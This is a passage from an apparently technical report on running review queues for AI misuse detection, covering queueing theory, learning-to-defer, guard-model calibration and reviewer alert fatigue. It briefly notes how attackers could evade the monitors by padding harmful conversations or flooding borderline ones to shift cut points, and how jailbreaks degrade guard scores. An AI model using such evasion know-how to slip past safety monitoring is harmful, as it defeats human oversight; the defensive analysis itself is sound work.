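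A manager who can't hire more reviewers should raise the cut point between ignoring and reviewing. Each review now displaces another one worth 145, so its real cost is 145 instead of 5. Economists call the difference a shadow price. At the higher cost, that cut point rises from 0.11% to 145 ÷ 4,500, or 3.2%, and the one between reviewing and blocking falls from 49.5% to 35.5%. A shortage of reviewers therefore justifies more automatic blocking as well as more ignoring.

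The 145 is an average for the band. Precision usually falls with the score, so the next conversation in line is probably worth less. A team can get a better estimate by counting how many harmful conversations its reviewers find among the lowest-scoring ones they reach each day.

Reviews also differ in length, so ranking by p × M is no longer enough. Let t be the number of minutes a review takes. Suppose the day's reading includes a conversation with a low value per minute and leaves out one with a higher value per minute. Moving a minute from the first to the second raises the total, and this stays true until the team has taken conversations in descending order of

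p × q × M ÷ t

and stopped when the time ran out. Wages don't affect the order, because a minute costs the same whichever conversation fills it. With M at 5,000 and q at 0.9, a 20-minute conversation with a 10% chance of harm is worth 22.5 a minute, and a two-minute one with a 2% chance is worth 45, so the short one goes first.

Facebook has used a measure of this kind. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the company's simulator for its moderation queues, which scores each job by the bad experiences a review would prevent relative to the effort it takes. A simple version of the score uses the predicted number of views, the severity and the review time. In misuse detection, dividing by review time would let a user push a harmful conversation down the list by padding it with pages of harmless text. An operator might therefore cap t, or use the average review time for the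 category.

### How long each tier waits

Value per minute settles which conversations to read when some will go unread. How long the others wait is a matter for queueing theory. Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, studied lines in which priority and not arrival time decides who goes next, such as messages waiting for a crowded communication channel. Odoni (2006), in *Queueing Systems*, a set of lecture slides, derives the average wait for tier k with a single server:

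wait for tier k = W₀ ÷ [(1 − load of all higher tiers) × (1 − load of tier k and all higher tiers)]

Load is the share of the server's time that a tier needs. W₀ is the base delay, the average time left on whatever the server is doing when a new item arrives. The first bracket accounts for higher-tier items that arrive later and jump ahead, and the second accounts for items already waiting at the same level or above. The formula assumes that items arrive at random at a steady rate and that the server finishes one item before starting another. If review times follow an exponential distribution, the formula keeps the same form for several reviewers who work at the same average speed, but with a different base delay.

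In the running example, the top band uses 14% of review capacity. The middle band would use 93%, which is too much, so suppose the operator raises the middle cut point until that band uses 82%. The table shows this case and three others, with waits as multiples of the base delay.

| Load of second tier | Total load | Top tier waits | Second tier waits | Single unranked queue waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
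| 70% | 84% | 1.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| 82% | 96% | 1.2 | 29 | 25 |
| 85% | 99% | 1.2 | 116 | 100 |
| 93% | 107% | 1.2 | no limit | no limit |

If the base delay is three minutes and the total load is 96%, top-tier alerts wait three and a half minutes on average and second-tier alerts wait almost 90 minutes. In an unranked queue, the average wait would be 75 minutes for all alerts. When reviews in both tiers take equally long, ranking shortens the wait for top-tier alerts and lengthens it for second-tier alerts, but doesn't change the overall average wait.

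Thirty more conversations a day raise the total load from 96% to 99% and quadruple the second tier's wait, but barely change the top tier's. Makhijani and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated moving one queue to a review centre in Texas. The centre's load rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time from arrival to decision rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds. A team that looks efficient because its reviewers are never idle is therefore at risk of very long queues if volume rises even slightly.

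### Response-time promises and items nobody reaches

A promised response time has to cover nearly every item in the tier, but the formula gives only averages. In a first-come queue at 96% load with widely varying review times, about 5% of items wait more than three times the average. If the second tier behaves similarly, its average wait of an hour and a half allows a promise of about four and a half hours, which about one item in twenty would still miss. The formula also doesn't account for nights. If reviewers work eight hours a day, a conversation flagged just after they leave waits 16 hours, whatever its tier, so a one-hour promise for the top tier requires a night shift.

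A review team cannot promise a waiting time for a tier that takes the total load past 100% of capacity. Cobham's *Letter to the Editor* (1955) corrects the original paper, noting that the formula does not hold when work arrives faster than the system can handle it. According to Odoni's slides, the tiers that fit within capacity then have finite waits, the next tier gets whatever time is left over and its waits grow without limit, and the tiers below it get no review time.

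With the full middle band in the queue, 70 conversations a day go unread. If reviewers take the oldest first, the backlog reaches 2,100 after 30 days, and a new conversation in the band then waits about two and a half days. If they take the highest scores first, most of the band gets a same-day review, but the 70 lowest-scoring conversations each day never get one. The average wait then looks excellent because it excludes unread conversations. Those unread conversations are in effect in the ignored tier, although nobody chose the cut point. An operator should count them separately and give them an expiry date.

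One way to prevent starvation is to raise an item's rank as it waits. Makhijani and colleagues tested a formula that adds a term for time in the queue to the predicted chance of escalation. Giving that term more weight led to fewer broken promises about review time but slower handling of the escalated jobs. Another way is to reserve a share of reviewers' time for lower queues. Makhijani and colleagues simulated 51 queues in three groups. Two groups held most of the valuable jobs, and strict ranking placed the less valuable group between them. When there were few reviewers, strict ranking produced more value than splitting their time 60:40 between the two valuable groups and the less valuable one. With more reviewers, the split produced more value because it let them reach the valuable group that strict ranking had put last.

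When a team will eventually read everything, the right order depends on the cost of delay. According to Odoni's slides, a team minimises the total cost of waiting if it ranks classes by waiting cost per hour divided by average review time. A fraud in progress has a high waiting cost. An old conversation from an account that the operator has already suspended has almost none, however serious its content. Makhijani and colleagues use simulation instead of this rule because, at Facebook, arrivals and staffing fluctuate, demand can exceed capacity, and nobody knows how severe a post is until someone has reviewed it. Safety teams at AI companies probably face the same difficulties, as well as attackers who can choose when to be active.

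### What bands lose

Putting scores into bands discards the order inside each band. If reviewers pick 860 of the 930 middle-band conversations at random, the 70 they skip contain 2.3 harmful ones on average. If they read in score order and the last 70 have a precision of 1%, they miss 0.7. This loss occurs only in the band where review capacity runs out, because the order within a band doesn't change what gets read if the team reads all of it or none.

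Several results suggest that a few bands capture most of the benefit of a full ranking. McAfee's *Coarse Matching* considers how to ration electricity during shortages when customers value it differently. Under standard conditions on the two distributions involved, two priority classes achieve at least half of the gain from infinitely many. The share is 75% if both distributions are uniform and about 64% if both are normal. McAfee also cites Wilson's result that the loss shrinks with the square of the number of classes, so in the uniform case three classes achieve 89% and four achieve 94%.

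*Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (Chen and Dong, 2021) finds a similar pattern when the aim is to shorten the queue by serving quick jobs first. At 95% load, the average queue has 19.0 jobs with no ranking, 8.2 with two classes and 6.0 with a full ranking by job length, so two classes give about 83% of the improvement from a full ranking. Two classes still halved the queue in one simulated case where the predictions explained only 3% of the variation in job length. These classes sort jobs by duration rather than value, so the percentages don't carry over to misuse queues, but the diminishing returns from adding classes probably do.

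McAfee's guarantee fails for distributions with very heavy tails, where a tiny share of items carries most of the value. Two classes can separate the extreme items from the middling ones or the middling from the worthless, but not both, and in the limit they capture almost none of the value. Misuse is closer to this case than electricity is. Most conversations are worth nothing to review, and if the loss from a missed harm ranges from 500 to 50,000, a few are worth a hundred times as much as others with the same score. This is a reason to put extra cut points near the top, or to give the most severe categories their own tier.

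### Where to put a cut point between two tiers

The position of a cut point can matter more than the number of tiers. Suppose the queue at 96% load contains 67 harmful conversations, with 40 in the top band, 18 in the better half of the second tier and 9 in the worse half. The waiting-time formula then gives the average wait for a harmful conversation under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Load of each tier | Harmful in each tier | Average wait of a harmful conversation |
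|---|---|---|---|
| One queue | 96% | 67 | 25 |
| Two tiers, small top | 14%, 82% | 40, 27 | 12.4 |
| Two tiers, large top | 55%, 41% | 58, 9 | 9.4 |
| Three tiers | 14%, 41%, 41% | 40, 18, 9 | 8.9 |

Lowering the cut point achieves nearly as much as adding a third tier. This agrees with *Optimal Priority Assignment with Heterogeneous Waiting Costs*, which concludes that with two classes, everyone whose waiting cost is at least average can go in the higher one, and under heavy load practically everyone can. A small bottom class then absorbs nearly all of the delay. This result favors a large urgent tier, but it concerns only the total cost of waiting. A large urgent tier nearly doubles the wait for the 40 most suspicious conversations, from 1.2 to 2.2 base delays, and paging a specialist for more than half of the queue would be absurd.

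### How many tiers, and when to use a list

*Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* (Argon and Ziya, 2009) studies a problem much like misuse review. Customers belong to one of two types, and the service sees only the probability that each belongs to the more important type. If the cost of waiting is proportional to the time waited, adding priority classes always reduces costs, and serving the customer with the highest probability first is better than any finite number of classes. If the cost rises with the square of the waiting time, two classes do well in the paper's simulations and pure ranking does poorly, probably because pure ranking can leave a low-scoring customer waiting until the cost of that one wait is very large.

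In theory, then, a separate tier is useful only if it changes what somebody does. If two neighbouring tiers have the same owner, action and response time, merging them leaves every outcome unchanged as long as reviewers read in score order. Keeping them apart adds a cut point to maintain and leaves fewer reviews for measuring each tier's precision. Measuring a precision of 3.2% to within one percentage point takes about 1,200 reviewed conversations, more than a day's work for the whole team, and splitting the band doubles the work. A finer label might still help reviewers decide how closely to look, and the experiments on graded alarms bear on that question.

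An operator with four possible actions (ignore, queue, page and block) thus has reason for about four tiers, plus any that a severe category needs. *Coverage, Coarseness, and Classification* finds that two priority levels are enough for paying customers in a queue, whether the goal is social welfare or revenue. Uncertainty about the classification can justify one more level. *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* recommends a "mixed" group between two priority classes for customers whose probability of belonging to the higher class falls within a certain interval.

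Within the review tier, a ranked list is usually better than further bands because it needs no cut points and adjusts automatically to the number of reviewers available. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, apply this approach to network security by replacing a fixed alerting threshold with a risk score, so that analysts can work down the list until their time runs out. They assume that every alert takes equally long to check, which they acknowledge may be an oversimplification. Ndichu and colleagues recommend judging such a ranking by its top k items, where k is the number of alerts analysts can handle in a day. In the running example, k is 1,000, so a classifier that improves the order only below the top 1,000 does not help the reviewers.

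A ranked list still needs a cutoff, or reviewers on a quiet day will read conversations that aren't worth reviewing. It also can't alert anyone to an urgent case. A sensible arrangement is therefore a ranked list that stops at the 0.11% cut point, with separate tiers above it for conversations that require paging someone or blocking immediately.

### Choosing alerts when analysts are scarce

Operations researchers have studied the same shortage in security operations centres. *A Two-Step Approach to Optimal Selection of Alerts for Investigation* (Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, 2019) criticises ad hoc filters that ignore how critical the affected system is, how many analysts are available and how demand varies. The same team's *Understanding Tradeoffs Between Throughput, Quality, and Cost of Alert Analysis* adds that the quality of analysis depends on the analysts' mix of expertise. The catch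 rate q therefore varies with who reads the alert, and hiring ten novices may add less than hiring three experts.

Better break scheduling can also get more out of the same staff without changing a cut point. In *PCAM*, Chen, Duncklee and colleagues (2022) use past alert statistics to plan analysts' breaks before a shift starts, so that as few true alerts as possible arrive when nobody can cover them. This relies on attacks following past patterns, and an attacker who learns the schedule has a reason to depart from those patterns.

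### Training the classifier and the hand-over together

So far the classifier has been fixed, and the operator has only chosen how to use its scores. Learning-to-defer methods train the system to decide which cases to hand to a person. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, trace these methods to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who trained the classifier and the deferral rule together. The training counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it hands over.

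An operator who picks the more accurate classifier and adds reviewers afterwards can end up with the worse combination. In a made-up example, half of the doubtful cases are insults that depend on context, and half are technical chemistry. Reviewers judge 95% of the insults correctly but only 60% of the chemistry. One classifier is right 80% of the time on both, and another is right 60% of the time on insults and 90% on chemistry. The first is better alone, with 80% overall against 75%. But if reviewers take all the insults and the classifier decides the chemistry, the combination is right 87.5% of the time with the first classifier and 92.5% with the second.

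Early methods assign a fixed penalty to each review, so they can still produce 10,000 flags for 1,000 review slots. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) adds a queue. Lykouris and Weng criticise the usual practice of sending reviewers every post whose expected harm falls between two fixed thresholds. This practice ignores how uncertain the harm is, although reviews are more valuable for more uncertain posts. It also overloads reviewers at busy times and underuses them at quiet times. Their rule estimates the harm from leaving a post to the machine over its lifetime, and adds the post to the queue only if a weighted version of this estimate exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting.

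Saketos and colleagues show that the system should defer to a reviewer when the expected cost of the machine's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the future cost of lengthening the queue. If nothing else arrives, an item that joins a queue of b others waits for b + 1 reviews. If each of those reviews adds a waiting cost of 1 in the running example, the lower cut point is about 0.36% with ten conversations waiting and 2.4% with a hundred. Later arrivals would raise the cut point further. In their tests on mathematical and medical questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when reviews were slow, and none when each review finished before the next question came.

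A cut point that moves with the backlog creates two problems in misuse detection. The same conversation might get a review on Tuesday and none on Friday, which is hard to explain to a regulator. Worse, an attacker can flood the service with borderline conversations to raise the cut point just before sending a harmful one. An operator can limit both problems by letting the backlog move only the lower boundary of the review tier.

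Both methods also get labels only for the items that are reviewed. If the classifier wrongly scores some kind of harm as safe, nobody reviews it and the error goes unnoticed. Saketos and colleagues initially assume that the classifier is unreliable at every confidence level, and defer to reviewers until the reviews show otherwise. Lykouris and Weng reserve a place in the queue for posts whose labels would most improve the classifier. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, either method would need a great many reviews to reveal anything about low scores. Both also assume that reviewers are always right.

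Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. Their reviewers improve during a warm-up and then tire. In one example, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% and then falls towards 70%. The system counts the cases each person has handled and sends them fewer hard ones late in the session. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue when the same share of cases went to reviewers. But the reviewers were simulated, and their fatigue depended only on the number of cases. A queue in which 97% of alerts are false might tire people differently. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses staffing limits by learning which agent is good at which task while keeping each agent within a separate long-run workload limit.

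## Benchmark tests: whether a score can be read as a probability

In the cost example, review becomes worthwhile at a 0.11% chance of harm and automatic blocking at 49.5%. An operator can use these thresholds only if it knows the chance of harm each score represents. Researchers study this with benchmarks, which are collections of prompts and responses labeled harmful or harmless.

### How a guard model produces a score

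A guard model reads a conversation and a written policy, then predicts the first word of its verdict. Like any language model, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software takes the probabilities of the two verdict tokens, usually "safe" and "unsafe", and rescales them to add up to 1. If the model gives 60% to "unsafe", 20% to "safe" and 20% to everything else, the score is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

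This is the probability of a word, and the calculation does not tie it to how often such conversations turn out to be harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested several guard models on a prompt containing only a single space. WildGuard, an open guard model, gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%, while one version of Aegis-Guard gave it 29.4%. The word "unsafe" is hardly dangerous without context, but when it was the whole prompt, Llama-Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%.

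### Measuring the gap between scores and outcomes

To make a reliability diagram, the tester sorts the items into bins by score, then plots the share of harmful items in each bin against the bin's average score. If the guard is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The table shows invented results for 1,000 items, of which 390 are harmful.

| Score | Items | Average score | Share harmful | Gap |
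|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 0.05 | 10% | 5 points |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.50 | 40% | 10 points |
| 0.8 to 1 | 400 | 0.95 | 75% | 20 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin. Here it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 11.5 points, or 0.115. Many researchers, including Liu and colleagues, instead bin items by confidence and compare it with the share of correct verdicts. Confidence is the probability of the verdict the guard chose, so a score of 0.05 counts as a "safe" verdict with 95% confidence.

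The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. If every item in the table has its bin's average score, the Brier score is 0.162. Replacing the three scores with 0.10, 0.40 and 0.75 would reduce the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.144, because the bins would still mix harmful and harmless items. A low ECE is not evidence that a guard can tell harmful items from harmless ones. A guard that gave all 1,000 items a score of 0.39 would also have an ECE of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.238.

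### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. They left out commercial moderation services, whose scores they did not think could simply be read as probabilities. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. Both are above 10%, the level beyond which Liu and colleagues consider calibration poor. Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence, so a review tier based on mid-range scores would receive few cases.

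Jailbreaks made the scores for prompts much less reliable as probabilities. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. F1 can be high when calibration is poor because it depends only on which side of the cutoff each item falls. Calibration also varied with the chat model that wrote the response. Llama-Guard2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from one model and 39.4% on responses from another. These groups held only 62 and 33 responses, so the figures are imprecise, but an operator that replaces its chat model shouldn't assume that the guard's scores will still correspond to the same probabilities.

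By 2026, researchers were training guards with calibration in mind. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the overconfidence to the one-word verdict, since a model can learn to answer "unsafe" whenever a text contains an alarming phrase. Their LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. To convert it to a probability, they assume that harmful and harmless texts are equally common.

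Across seven datasets, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875. Llama Guard 3 followed at 0.0951, and the largest Qwen3Guard had 0.1384, even though it was slightly better at ranking harmful items above harmless ones. Lek and colleagues also report overconfident errors, which are wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, as a share of all items. LLaDA-Guard's rate was low, and Qwen3Guard's was much higher. This rate is more relevant to an operator than ECE, because a confident false flag can lead to an automatic block and a confident miss puts a harmful item in the ignored tier. It would be more useful if it counted false flags and misses separately.

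Much of the drop in the best guards' average ECE, from 14.4% in 2024 to 8.75% in 2026, comes from differences between the tests. WildGuard averaged 14.4% on Liu and colleagues' prompts but 10.9% on the mixture that Lek and colleagues used. Both teams tested it on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a public chatbot, and its ECE was 19.8% in the earlier test and 8.0% in the later one, presumably because the teams prepared the data or calculated the ECE differently. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, LLaDA-Guard still had an ECE of 16%, compared with 7% for Llama Guard 3.

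*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a response still being written will end up unsafe. At each of the first few steps, it reads the 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities, not just the token the chat model chose. For training, the chat model continued each unfinished response 16 times, and a judge model marked each result as safe or unsafe. The training target was the share marked unsafe, so 4 out of 16 gave a target of 25%. After ten steps on one combination of chat model and dataset, ProbGuard had an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.098 for the best alternative. It had the best Brier score in all nine combinations and the best ECE in eight.

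An operator could use such an estimate to stop a response early, but these results don't measure error against human labels. The targets come from the team's own judge model, whose verdicts ProbGuard learned to predict and the other guards did not. The Brier scores also aren't comparable with LLaDA-Guard's, because Huang and colleagues measure the distance to a proportion such as 25% rather than to an outcome of 0 or 1. Each target is a multiple of one sixteenth, so no single target can distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%.

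*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared dedicated guards with general-purpose language models on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. The guards had an average ECE of 0.13 on data that did not overlap with their known training sets, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the general-purpose models, flagged 85% of the harmless items. Its ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. The ECE on harmless items matters most to an operator worried about rare harm, because nearly all of the operator's traffic is harmless.

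### Repairing the scores

An operator can often correct the scores without retraining the guard. The common repairs differ mainly in how many labels they need.

| Repair | What it estimates | Labels needed | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | A small set, preferably from the same kind of traffic | None |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | A somewhat larger set with enough of both classes | None |
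| Isotonic regression | A rising step function | Often thousands, spread over the whole range of scores | Creates ties |
| Contextual calibration | The guard's bias on a blank input | None | None |

**Temperature scaling** converts each score to log-odds, divides it by a number T called the temperature, and converts the result back to a score. The operator chooses the T that makes the labels in a held-out set most probable. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. In Hu's tests, the best temperatures for the six general-purpose models ranged from 2.7, which would turn a score of 0.99 into 0.85, to 9.0, which would turn it into 0.62. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

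Hu fitted the temperatures on one half of a pool of items and tested them on the other half, which is the easiest case. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one dataset of 450 prompts and applied them to every dataset. This lowered the average ECE for prompts by at most 2.2 points for any guard, and raised it slightly for one. When they instead used 100 examples from the same source as the test data, Llama-Guard's ECE on that source's prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the temperature fitted on the 450 prompts.

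**Platt scaling.** This repair also moves the whole scale up or down:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The operator fits a and b to labelled items by logistic regression. Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. That is a serious limitation for a guard that is heavily biased towards one verdict, as Llama-3.1-8B was in Hu's test.

In **isotonic regression**, the operator sorts the labelled items by score and, wherever a higher score goes with a lower harm rate, averages the neighbouring rates until they never fall as the score rises. For example, if four equally large groups have harm rates of 2%, 10%, 6% and 40%, the middle two merge at 8%. This method can correct almost any pattern of miscalibration, but with few harmful examples it may fit noise. All items in the same final group get the same calibrated score, so reviewers should keep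 the original score to order them.

**Contextual calibration** divides the probability of each verdict by the probability the guard gives that verdict on a blank input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, so a real prompt with a 1% chance gets a ratio of 2 for "unsafe" and about 1 for "safe". After rescaling, its unsafe score is about 0.67.

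In Liu and colleagues' test, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, but these averages include two datasets that contain only harmful prompts. On such data, a method that makes the guard call everything unsafe can achieve a very low ECE. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.1% on one of these datasets but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Llama-Guard3's ECE fell on both all-harmful datasets but rose from 14.5% to 21.7% on ToxicChat, where about 13% of prompts are harmful. An operator whose traffic is almost entirely harmless should therefore be wary of methods like contextual calibration that need no labeled data.

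### From a half-harmful benchmark to rare harm

Even a perfectly recalibrated score is correct only for the mix of items used to recalibrate it, so the operator still has to convert it to the real base rate with Elkan's method. On a benchmark where half the items are harmful, a calibrated score of 0.99 means the odds that an item is harmful are 99 to 1. In traffic where 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, those odds become 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%.

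| Calibrated score on a half-harmful benchmark | If 1 in 100 items is harmful | If 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 50% |

The 0.11% cut point for review corresponds to a benchmark score of about 0.92, and the 49.5% cut point for blocking corresponds to about 0.9999. The whole review tier therefore fits inside the top bin of an ordinary ten-bin reliability diagram. If a guard gives 0.9999 where 0.99 would be right, the error on the benchmark is less than one percentage point, but after the correction the operator believes an item has a 50% chance of being harmful when the real chance is 1%.

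The correction subtracts about 9.2 from every score's log-odds. This is Platt scaling with a = 1, and LLaDA-Guard needs the same adjustment because it assumes equally common classes. Temperature scaling can't replace it. A temperature of 3 turns a score of 0.001 into 0.09, which may be right on a balanced benchmark but is far too high for ordinary traffic.

The operator also has to know the base rate, which it can estimate from an audit sample of live traffic. If the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,000, a score of 0.99 could mean a probability of harm anywhere from 0.33% to 3.2%. For rare harms, this uncertainty may matter more than the differences in ECE between good guards. Live traffic usually differs from a benchmark in other ways too.

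### What benchmarks cannot show

Harmless messages from real users can look quite different from harmless test prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal activity. They set a cut point to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied it to real users' harmless prompts. With one detector on the Llama-2 model, the false-positive rate was 23.6% on ToxicChat and 20.0% on another collection of real prompts. Choosing the cut point on real prompts controlled false positives better, but the detectors then missed most attacks of some types despite ranking well overall.

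The same problem arises between benchmarks, even with calibrated scores. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set cut points for flagging unsafe images with a target false-positive rate of 5%. The actual rates were 5.1% and 6.0% on new images from the same benchmark, depending on the scoring method, and 19.5% and 17.4% on a different benchmark. With a stricter target, the actual rate can exceed the target by a larger factor. One version of the detector in *SALLIE* (2026) had a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% on validation data and 6% on test text. In the running example, an increase of that size would raise the number of false flags from about 1,000 to 60,000 a day.

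A benchmark also contains only the attacks its makers knew about. The same version of SALLIE's detector caught 99% of the attacks from one source and missed all 140 from another. An average of the two rates would be wrong for both sources, and it would not measure how well the detector catches attacks invented later.

Calibration tests treat the labels as correct, but people and models disagree about what is harmful. Huang and colleagues had three leading language models judge a dataset of labeled responses. The models agreed with 74% to 80% of the labels, and rated as unsafe 39% to 49% of the responses that were labeled safe. Tehabsim and colleagues checked two well-known benchmarks by hand and concluded that the labels did not reliably track harm that someone could act on.

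Random label errors can also make a good guard look overconfident. If 5% of harmful items are labeled safe and 5% of safe items are labeled harmful, a group with a true harm rate of 99% will appear to have a rate of about 94%. If the guard learned from the same mistaken labels, it will instead look better calibrated than it is, because repeating those mistakes improves its test results.

The top alert tier depends on a tiny fraction of scores at the extreme high end, and benchmarks have far too few items to check them. To confirm with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 10,000 items with a score near 0.9999 is harmless, a tester would need about 30,000 such items, even if every one turned out to be harmful. Hu's whole collection has about 1,400 items, and few public benchmarks have more than several thousand.

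Calculating the ECE on live traffic wouldn't help, because it weights each bin by its size. In the running example, the band above the strict cut point holds 140 of 1,000,000 conversations and has a precision of 29%. If the guard scored all of them at 0.99, its scores would be about 70 points too high in the band where mistakes matter most, but this would add only about 0.01 points to the total ECE. For tiers, an operator should look at the error in each band separately.

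### When a good ranking is enough

Many decisions about a review queue can be made without probabilities. If all items belong to one category, errors on them are about equally serious, and reviewers work from the top until their time runs out, only the order matters. Dividing every log-odds by 3 or subtracting 9.2 from each leaves that order unchanged. An operator in this position should work on improving the classifier's ranking rather than its calibration.

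Of the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, but it missed 54% of harmful items. Hu then measured how much the error rate would fall if people took over the half of the items on which each model was least confident. With Gemma-2-9B, the error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, down from 17.3% overall. With OLMo-2-7B, it was still 24.7%, and temperature scaling would not have changed either model's rate on that half.

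Hu also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. These ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six general-purpose models, but the token probabilities were better at identifying likely mistakes. A team that chose between the two by ECE would therefore have sent reviewers a worse selection of cases.

An operator needs probabilities to rank a likely minor harm against an unlikely grave one, to decide when the next item is no longer worth reviewing, or to judge whether it can safely block an item without human review. A single estimate for each band of alerts is enough, so the operator doesn't need an accurate probability for every item. If reviewers find that 29% of the alerts in a band are correct, the operator can use 29% for the whole band, whatever scores the guard gave. This estimate comes from the operator's own traffic at the real base rate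 and doesn't have to be converted from a benchmark result.

### What an update does to a cut point

Cut points can stop working after a model update, even if the new version ranks items as well as the old one. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They set each probe's cut point to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying language model without changing the probe or cut point.

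The first phase of the study mostly tested updates that turned a raw language model into one that follows instructions, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests. The second phase mostly tested updates to models that already followed instructions, and the rate at least doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. The phases also differed in their data and in how the probes read the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

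In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after an update, while AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. A team that checked only AUROC would have seen almost nothing wrong. At the running example's volume, false flags sent to reviewers would have risen from about 10,000 a day to about 151,000. Recall rose from 40% to 79%, but precision would have fallen from 0.39% to 0.05%.

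Shire and Kim could correct the false-positive rate without new labels. They kept 1,000 harmless prompts from before the update, scored them with the new model, and moved the cut point until it again flagged 1% of them. In the nine tests of the first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target. It did not always restore recall, which in the worst case above ended at 35%, slightly below where it had started. Stored prompts also become less useful as real traffic drifts away from them.

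These probes were attached to a model that changed. A separate guard that reads only text doesn't change when the chat model does, although the text it reads might. The guard does change when its developer releases a new version, as OpenAI warns users of its moderation service.

If an operator defines its urgent tier as "all scores above 0.95", any update that shifts the scores also changes which alerts are urgent. If an update raises most scores a little, specialists start getting paged for conversations that used to wait for a general reviewer, and nobody has a reason to object because the written policy is still being followed. The operator could instead define the tier by its measured precision, for example by requiring that at least a quarter of its alerts are correct. The 0.95 cutoff then becomes a setting that staff reset after each update using stored harmless prompts, then adjust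 as reviews come in. At 140 alerts a day, three days of reviews would measure a precision of 29% to within about four percentage points.

One of Shire and Kim's results suggests why defining a tier by a precision target would also help when an update makes a classifier flag too few cases, though they did not measure band precision. After an update to a Mistral model, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its former value, and recall fell from 74% to 37%. An operator using a fixed score would notice only that the queue had become shorter. With a precision target, the operator would see that precision had risen from about 0.7% to 6% at the running example's base rate, far above what the tier requires, and would lower the cut point, recovering many of the missed cases.

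## Laboratory experiments: how people respond to alerts that are often wrong

The cost calculations used a fixed reviewer catch rate of 90% in every tier. Experiments going back several decades suggest that this rate changes with the tier's precision and with what the screen shows. People who have seen mostly false alerts respond to fewer of the true ones, and people looking for something rare are more likely to miss it. But when alerts are usually accurate, people learn to trust the machine and tend to go along with its mistakes.

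### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

In a typical alarm experiment, a volunteer works on a main task while an alarm system monitors something else. The experimenter sets the alarms' precision, which is the share that are true, and counts how many the volunteer responds to. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) reviews early studies in which people tended to respond more slowly or stop responding when fewer than half of the alarms were true. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

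Bliss (2003) described two ways people cope with unreliable alarms. Some match probabilities, responding to about 30% of alarms when precision is 30%. Others respond to nearly every alarm or almost none. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found that the share of participants who responded to nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as precision rose from 50% to 90%. When precision was below 40%, many more participants ignored nearly all alarms.

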